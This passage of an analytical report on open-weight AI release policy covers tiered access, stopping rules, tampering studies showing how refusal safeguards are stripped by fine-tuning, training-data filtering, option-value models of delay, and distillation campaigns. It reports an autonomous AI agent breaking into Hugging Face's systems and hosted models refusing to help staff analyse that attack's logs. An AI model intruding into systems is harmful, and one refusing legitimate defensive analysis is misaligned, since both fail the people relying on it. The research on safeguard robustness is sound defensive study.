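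Vetted researchers who receive the weights can run such a study themselves. In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered scheme that includes this kind of access. Most models could remain open to everyone. A model that exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, who would have to meet security standards, as users of the UK Biobank's health data do. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving the weights.

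A sandbox is safer than sharing weights with selected recipients, who can leak them, as happened with LLaMA. But it gives researchers less freedom and needs continued funding. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any tier of access to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Z.AI combined several of these steps with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of choosing a release channel to suit the risk. However, Z.AI co-wrote their framework. They describe the order of events but don't report what the partners found or what finding would have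 kept the weights private.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in 2025, citing safety concerns. Such a delay provides useful information only if someone uses the time to test the model and a bad result could still change the plan.

### What evidence would stop a release

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should have to show credible evidence that a model's risks can be effectively mitigated before opening it. They suggest using a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about the model's safety to supporting evidence. But they leave the risk thresholds to government safety institutes, so they do not specify which test results should stop publication.

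Tests may be unable to prove that a model is safe before its weights are published. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations of Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A capable model may therefore never qualify for publication if its developer must prove it safe, but a dangerous model may be published if others must prove the danger and testers miss it.

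Zhang's own proposal addresses a narrower problem, which is that developers often leave unclear whom they are worried about. A model that adds nothing for a skilled laboratory might still help an amateur a great deal. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they run the tests, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description covers the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time.

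Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skill, infrastructure and computing budget, but not how long the attacker could keep trying. This matters because someone who has downloaded published weights can keep them until better methods arrive. A fuller description of the attacker would clarify what a test result covers and make results easier to compare between developers. It would not stop a release on its own, and Zhang does not settle how much risk is acceptable, leaving that to future work.

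Tse and colleagues come closer to a stopping rule. They sort models into three zones:

- Green allows full publication, provided that the risk remains broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.
- Yellow allows only restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights.
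- Red suspends or postpones release until the developer has evaluated the model again. A model enters this zone when it crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome defined for a particular field such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

A developer would therefore not publish the weights if there were evidence that a fine-tuned version crosses a red line, even if the unmodified model refused every dangerous request. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests necessary before any open-weight release. They would also set the limit lower than for a hosted model, since the developer cannot add protections after release.

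The zones still leave a lot to judgement. Developers are supposed to weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and where they will use it against society's capacity to withstand the harm, with no separate test for each factor. Tse and colleagues expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. They also recommend lighter checks for models well behind the best hosted ones. This could become a weakness as hosted models improve, because a model could be far behind the best of them and still be more dangerous than anything OpenAI would have published in 2025. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

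METR's advice to OpenAI would make any of these rules easier to check. Ideally, a developer would publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. If new tests require revisions, METR suggests showing the updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Someone outside the company would then know in advance which result should stop the release.

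## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

A very capable model could qualify for Tse and colleagues' green zone if its safeguards were part of the weights and survived any changes a downloader made. The developer would then give up less control by publishing, because it would have limited in advance what every copy could do.

Refusal training is the most common safeguard inside a language model, and anyone who holds the weights can easily remove it. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of a Financial Times report from May. Google, whose models also feature in the report, called such removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

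Refusal training is fragile because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and changes only what the model does with it. Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer either by training the model so that later tampering has little effect or by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data. In both cases, the developer has to finish the work before publishing the weights.

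### Training a model to resist tampering

Some tamper-resistant methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves as little as possible. Others, such as circuit breaking, train the model to disrupt its internal processing when a harmful topic comes up, so that it cannot produce a useful answer.

Such defences have usually done better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues write that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. A step is one small adjustment of the weights and can use several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

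*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test so far. It subjected 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its earlier score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its general abilities is of little use to an attacker. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

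Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. Four did about as badly as the undefended model. The fifth used TAR, a method that trains against simulated tampering, and its worst score was 0.12 lower. But even before tampering, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

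Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack. Booster, one of the two, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the same attack at full strength, neither defence brought any model's score below 0.82. A defence like Booster might still help a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a little harmful material mixed in, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguard.

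The test was not wholly independent, because Stephen Casper, a co-author, had helped develop another of the five defences. This hardly weakens a negative result, since he had a reason to want that defence to succeed. The size of the models is a more serious limitation. Most had 8 billion weights or fewer, although two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with in early trials. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defences that make a model refuse, not models that had never learned the dangerous material.

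### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They tried to prevent the models from learning biology that could help someone create a biological threat.

The filter began with a list of keywords that an AI model had drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. It flagged any training document that contained two or more of these keywords. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version added a second check in the final phase, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This check used less than 1% of the computing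 power needed for training.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

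The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but stayed well below the level of an unfiltered model. Defences added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Those defences could also be disabled by accident, as fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text soon did to circuit breaking. The same text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats at all. One would expect these results if a model with a suppressed ability only needs to recover it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject.

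Teaching a model the subject can still take little computation. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training, and the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable texts, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Someone starting from nothing would not have the ready-made collection that O'Brien and colleagues had.

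Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Anthropic found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities and keep useful ones, but Casper and colleagues note that it appeared ineffective in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, even without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that included the abstract. They also tried to teach the models false biology, but this often raised their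 scores on the dangerous questions.

How much this weakness matters depends on what a model can do with a document. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that the model would add little, because an attacker who can search for the right paper could just read it. This was reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions, but it is less convincing for a system that can follow a long procedure, notice what has gone wrong and try something else. Such a system can help even a person who already has the paper.

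The paper's joint lead author has since changed his mind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) writes that the footnote's reasoning was based too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He says he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety". His experimental results stand, but he thinks filtering protects against less than the paper implied.

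### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering works best when the dangerous material is easy to separate from the rest. In the data that O'Brien and colleagues used, more than 90% of documents contained too few of the listed biology terms to need further review. A model can translate a contract or write a payroll program without knowing any virology, so most users lose nothing when virology is removed. Filtering does make the model less useful to biology researchers, because the stricter filter also removed many harmless documents.

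Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a more specialised topic within a field. This may be because a model can work out a missing detail from the material around it. When O'Brien first summarised the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics might derive dangerous instructions from general principles, and that the only sure way to stop it would be to remove the general knowledge or the ability to reason. The models in the study were too weak to test this seriously. The objection becomes more important as models reason better, and O'Brien himself now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities improve.

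Filtering is also poor at changing a model's general behaviour. It has done little to make models less toxic or more likely to refuse harmful requests, possibly because models can relearn such simple behaviour from a few examples.

Programming poses a different problem because defence and attack use the same skill. Repairing a flaw in a program requires finding it and understanding how it could be exploited. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that understands software well would keep much of what an attacker needs. Removing programming altogether would destroy much of the model's commercial value. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) also describes this trade-off. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. O'Brien was more hopeful in 2025 because,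 although he thought it plausible that separating them would be difficult, he had thought the same about biology.

In 2026, Moonshot AI tried to build a safeguard into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data while keeping general programming content. The company had found hacking material in both the texts and the practice tasks it used for general training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. Nobody outside the company has verified these results, which Moonshot announced in October. It plans to publish the weights by 4 November.

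The filter therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the unfiltered version. K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of the ability without reversing it. The scores don't measure how a copy would perform after someone fine-tuned it on the missing material. Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is more modest than preventing misuse. A filtered model could meet that aim and still help an attacker considerably.

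Filtering may also remove knowledge that a model needs to behave well. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge could be "naive" and fail to notice that someone was using it for harm. A determined attacker would remove the model's refusals anyway, so this weakness could matter more for a company that runs the model for the public and relies on it to recognise suspicious requests.

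### What the experts recommend

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated two techniques among the most important: filtering the training data, to reduce the risk of a release, and auditing with full access to the model, to measure that risk before deciding whether to publish. Such an audit includes fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. The institute rated tamper-resistant fine-tuning lower, saying people could undo it in minutes with a few dozen examples. It considered separate filters on requests and answers useful only for preventing accidents and hindering unskilled users.

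The ratings are the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers, some of whom had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and the institute said future research could change them. The later evidence supports its low opinion of tamper-resistant training but makes the high rating for filtering look somewhat generous, at least for models that can use documents and tools. The case for audits has become stronger, because a developer cannot tell from a safeguard's design how long it will last.

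Bengio and colleagues reached a similar overall view in November 2025. They found that filtering could prevent misuse more robustly than "unlearning", an attempt to remove knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. But they judged that, overall, technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". The failures that Hossain and colleagues reported in 2026 are consistent with that judgement.

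Better methods may make tampering harder, but Casper and colleagues doubt that any could make it impossible. They write that someone with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can hope only to make the work onerous enough to deter attackers. How onerous it must be depends on the attacker. Having to spend a few thousand dollars and collect texts for a month might deter a bored teenager, but not a criminal group that expects to earn far more. The safeguards also have to remain a deterrent for as long as the weights exist.

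## The argument for holding back a release

Since neither tests nor safeguards offer lasting assurance, some people conclude that a developer should keep a capable model's weights private until it knows more. This argument does not require anyone to show that the model is dangerous. It has five premises, and each supports a different step:

- **Nobody can reverse publication.** A developer that learns of a danger afterwards therefore cannot respond by withdrawing the model.
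- **Evidence of danger may come later.** This gives the developer something to wait for.
- **Some of that evidence would call for withdrawal.** If the developer would keep the model available whatever it learned, the power to withdraw it would be worth nothing.
- **The possible harm is large compared with the cost of delay, even allowing for how unlikely it is.** Otherwise waiting might be useful but not worth the price.
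- **Holding the model back really withholds the capability.** This connects the developer's decision with what happens in the world, and it fails if thieves take the weights or a rival publishes an equally capable model.

The permanence of a release is the least disputed part of this argument, since supporters of open release such as Buytaert accept it. People disagree more about how large the harm could be and whether one developer can prevent it.

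### The value of deciding later

Economists first studied this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop a natural area if the development is irreversible, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of land now, in a second period, or never. The owner doesn't know today what the land will be worth in the second period, developed or undeveloped, but will know when that period begins.

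Let $B_2(1,\theta)$ be the second-period benefit with development and $B_2(0,\theta)$ the benefit without it, where $\theta$ stands for whatever is still unknown. An owner who leaves the land alone at first can find out $\theta$ and then pick the better of the two. An owner who settles the plan today can only pick whichever is better on average. The difference is the option value:

$$E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),B_2(1,\theta)\}]-\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

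The value of learning before deciding is never negative, because an owner who learns more first can still make the choice she would have made without the information. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change her mind. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages and so left this value out.

Waiting has option value even for a developer who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome. Publishing weights is like developing land in that it cannot be undone. OpenAI reasoned this way when it offered GPT-3 as a hosted service and widened access over time. It thought this was safer than an open release, where "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

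### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the idea to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, each sector that has adopted it has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

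Society learns from the absence of bad news. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ the rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as none occurs,

$$\dot{\mu}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

If $\mu$ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, 20 years without one would reduce $\mu$ to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the technology once today's gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is proportional to $\mu\lambda\eta$. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one, however bad a disaster might be. The case for delay therefore depends entirely on irreversibility. If some sectors could not switch back, those with the least to lose should adopt it first, and the others should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

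Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which half the sectors would be stuck with the new technology and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage, and a short delay takes little away from its large long-run gains. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

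Acemoglu and Lensman say the numbers are hugely uncertain, and they chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, so these decades are not a forecast for AI. The role of $\eta$ does carry over to published weights. Honest users can stop using a published model that proves harmful, but nobody can make malicious users stop. Publication also rules out the gradual approach. A regulator can let low-risk sectors use a hosted model first, but cannot control the order in which people use a file that anyone can download.

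### A two-period example

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each period people can use it. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it will cause a total harm of 30. Everyone learns whether it is dangerous after the first period, even if the developer has not published the weights.

- If the developer publishes now, people get the benefit in both periods, and the expected harm is 5% of 30. The result is $2-1.5=0.5$.
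- If it waits, people get nothing in the first period. It then publishes only if the model is safe, which gives $0.95$.
- If it hosts the model first, people get the first-period benefit. Hosted models can do harm too, so suppose that the developer shuts a dangerous one down after a fifth of the harm has occurred. The result is $1-0.3+0.95=1.65$.

Publishing now has a positive expected value and is still the worst of the three. For a general harm $H$ and probability of danger $p$, waiting beats publishing when

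$$H>\frac{1}{p}+1,$$

which is 21 when $p$ is 5%. Someone who treated the decision as now or never would publish as long as the benefits exceeded the expected harm, which they do up to a harm of 40. Option value changes the decision for any harm between 21 and 40. In that range, a developer that only compares benefits with expected harm will publish a model that it should have held back for a period.

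Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, for someone who has already decided to wait, from the net advantage of waiting. Here the value of learning is 0.95, because a developer that waited and learned nothing would do best never to publish, which yields zero. The net advantage of waiting also subtracts the 0.5 that the developer gives up by not publishing now, which leaves 0.45. The developer should use the net advantage to decide whether to wait.

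### When publication brings more benefit than hosting

The example assumes that users gain as much from a hosted model as from a published one. An incident in July 2026 shows one way this can be false. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that hosted models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with their own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

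Suppose a published model brings a benefit of $b$ per period and a hosted one still brings 1. The table shows how large $b$ must be for publishing immediately to be better than hosting the model for one period and then publishing it if it proves safe.

| Harm if dangerous | Publish now ($b=1$) | Wait ($b=1$) | Host first ($b=1$) | $b$ needed to justify publishing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
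| 30 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 2.1 |
| 100 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.8 |

If the harm is moderate, publication needs to be only a third more valuable than hosting, which is easy to believe for some uses. If the harm is 100, publication must be almost five times as valuable. A hosted trial is then no better than waiting, because even a fifth of that harm is too much to risk.

Commey compares release policies in a more detailed model and assumes that publication with safeguards brings more than four times the yearly benefit of permanent hosting. With his starting values, the best policy gives selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and permanent hosting is clearly worse. He then tries 2,048 combinations of values. Permanent hosting is best in 31.5% of the combinations where the extra benefit of publication is in the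 lowest quarter of its range, and in 6.5% of those where it is in the highest quarter. The values are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they show how much the conclusion depends on a benefit that nobody has measured well.

Estimates of harm are also uncertain. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It guesses that publishing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than offering them only as hosted services with good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, a 0.1% chance would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the larger figure depends on a higher probability or deadlier pandemics.

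The author valued the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing weights rather than hosting the model were as large. He still thought publication would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could study the weights and help prevent a takeover by AI systems. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models. The author's conclusion depends on the disputed benefit to safety research, and he was unwilling to campaign for publication on that basis.

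### When the truth does not come out

The example also assumes that the developer learns the truth by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as people use a technology more widely. If a model's dangers show up only in use, a developer that keeps it on a private server for a year will learn nothing about them. In the example, such a developer would end up with zero, which is worse than publishing at once.

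Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on how many sectors adopt the technology, although they accept that early use might teach people more. Hosting a model lets people learn something from its use while the developer can still withdraw it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends a similar approach to AI in general, using small-scale experiments to reveal harms while people can still contain them.

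Learning may also be incomplete. Suppose that the developer discovers a danger during the waiting period only with probability $r$, and publishes if it finds nothing. Waiting then yields

$$0.95-1.45(1-r),$$

which is better than publishing at once only if $r$ is above about 69%. A developer that waits without serious testing may therefore lose a period's benefit and publish the dangerous model anyway. Hosting first is more forgiving. If it brings the same benefit as publication and adds nothing to the total harm, the worst that can happen is that the developer learns nothing and ends up where immediate publication would have left it.

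### Whether the argument forbids all publication

Tests cannot prove that a model is safe, but this uncertainty alone does not justify withholding every model indefinitely. In the example, publishing now is better than waiting when the possible harm is small. With a harm of 10, publishing now yields 1.5 and pure waiting yields 0.95. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, as Buytaert reports.

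The answer also changes as people learn more about the danger. If a period of testing and hosted use lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 2%, waiting another period is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 51, so a developer facing a harm of 30 should publish. Safeguards can also strengthen the case for publishing by lowering the risk. According to a guess in the 2025 forum post, removing virology from the training data, or making the model unlearn it, might cut the risk of bioterrorism by half or two-thirds. Halving the 5% chance in the example raises the value of publishing now to 1.25, against 0.975 for waiting.

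A delay can also have a fixed end. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, another forum post, proposes a period of "responsible disclosure" if open-weight models seem likely to catch up with hosted ones. The developer would first let people use the model in their defences, perhaps through an API, and publish the weights afterwards.

The objection is right about the most dangerous models. If a model could cause a harm of 1,000, publishing would be better than waiting only once the chance of danger fell to about 0.1%, and no existing test can support such a figure. The argument would then keep the weights private indefinitely. Its supporters should openly accept this, and also that the argument is open to abuse, because anyone can get the answer "wait" by naming a large enough harm. A developer or regulator relying on it therefore needs to say what the harm is, how a person could cause it with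 the weights, and what evidence would lower the estimate.

### Benefits lost through delay

Delay also causes permanent losses. A patient who dies before researchers can use a model to find a treatment will not benefit if the model is published later. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that lost benefits and the costs of a policy can both be irreversible, so a decision-maker must consider both.

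The example includes one such loss, the first-period benefit, but assumes that delay doesn't affect the second-period benefit. Suppose delay permanently reduces the later benefit to a share $k$ of its original value, perhaps because potential users have built their work around something else. Waiting then yields $0.95k$. With a harm of 30, waiting is still better than publishing unless delay destroys about 47% of the later benefit. With a harm of 22, just above the point where waiting becomes better, a loss of just over 5% is enough to change the decision.

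The harm from a release and the benefits lost by waiting are both permanent, but they are not equal, because a developer that regrets waiting can still stop the loss by publishing. This difference matters less if the harm is modest or the developer keeps extending the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to one of its own unreleased models.

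### Reacting after a first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it would be a mistake to campaign for early restrictions. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, after one happens. He concludes that campaigners should spend their limited influence on early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

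He believes that a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not think this is true of criminals who use open-weight models for hacking. He expects them to do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments will then panic and ban open-weight AI long before hackers bring down the internet. If defenders can cope, no ban will be necessary.

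Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but applies the same reasoning. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks an AI-assisted anthrax campaign that killed two people would be enough to make the government act.

A ban on new releases cannot recall models that are already public. Alexander's plan therefore works only if society can live permanently with the most capable model published before the ban takes effect. That model may be more capable than the one used in the first disaster, because governments need time to respond. People will also keep finding ways to get more out of it. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 supports his view that officials can act quickly after an alarming report, but the order worked only because Anthropic still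 held the weights.

The plan also depends on a small disaster happening before a large one. Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful. Suppose that someone attempts a serious biological attack once every two years on average, and that AI goes from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand within one year. The chance that nobody tries during that year is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Alexander also expects AI to make attacks more frequent. If AI doubled their frequency, the chance would still be about 37%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that an early warning is far from certain when attacks are rare.

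He replies that hacking alone will probably get people's attention. It may, but a government alarmed by hacking could restrict only the models that are good at it. Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped with an attack. That is difficult if the attacker ran the model on his own computer, and a death toll of two instead of one would not show that AI was involved.

If the size of each step were limited, the first disaster, should one occur, would be more likely to be small. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that gains more than society does if a technology goes well, or suffers less if it goes badly, and that may know more than the regulator. They show that the regulator can secure the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. For model weights, the cap would limit how much more capable each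 newly published model could be than those already public. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set this limit and how to enforce it.

Alexander's advice is mainly about political influence, which campaigners have to ration. A developer that holds back its own model uses none of that influence, so his argument gives the developer little reason to publish. He also doubts that open-weight AI can last in the long run.

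### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Buytaert would normally let developers publish and would regulate the people who build and use products instead. In *Responsibility follows control*, he supports blocking a release only when such measures could not prevent a serious danger in time. A government should first have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
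2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, rather than shift access to another country or distribution channel?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable harm to whole systems, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this level, but he thought one eventually would.

His questions address two of the premises, how large the harm is and whether holding back a release withholds anything. His demand for clear evidence is harder to reconcile with the premise that evidence may come late. If clear evidence were required, a government that knew only that a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous would have to allow its release, even though waiting is worth nearly twice as much as publishing in the two-period example.

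A government arguably needs stronger evidence to block a release than a developer needs to keep its own weights private, because the government is overriding somebody else's decision. Buytaert also warns that rules only the largest companies can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. A government could require a short delay on weaker evidence than a ban would need, since it can lift the delay if the danger does not appear. But even a short delay would need a satisfactory answer to Buytaert's second question, and that answer depends on what other developers publish in the meantime.

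## Whether one developer's restraint keeps a capability out of reach

A developer that keeps its weights private keeps a capability out of reach only if nobody else can supply it. Another developer might publish an equally capable model, someone might steal the weights, a competitor might train its own model on answers from the developer's hosted model, or training might become cheap enough for many groups to repeat. Public evidence is strongest for rival releases and weakest for theft.

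### Rival releases

In 2019, researchers at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release of the model. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The leading US developers had kept the weights of their best models private, but that did not stop a foreign company from publishing the weights of a model that performed nearly as well.

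Restraint matters most when the leading developer exercises it. If the leader publishes its weights, the public gets abilities that nobody else could have supplied yet. A developer that is well behind keeps no capability out of reach by withholding its weights, because better models are already public.

Even if every developer in one country withheld its model weights, developers elsewhere could still publish theirs. Amodei wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that safety testing before release would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree to it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that US law can reach platforms and cloud companies at home but cannot easily reach developers and facilities abroad.

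### Theft of the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the original model with no loss of quality. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such secrets can help a competitor build its own model, but they don't give it a finished one.

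Theft also does not always make a capability public. A government that stole weights for military use would have good reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would give away its advantage. The developer's restraint would then still keep the capability from ordinary criminals, though not from that government. But if a thief or careless recipient shares the file publicly, as someone did with LLaMA, anyone can get it.

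### Distillation of a hosted model

A competitor can distil a hosted model without obtaining the weights, and can then publish the weights of its copy. Hosting a model therefore lets others copy some of its abilities even if the provider's security is perfect.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026).

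On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese firms of model distillation, among them Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of these firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic that month linked more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July.

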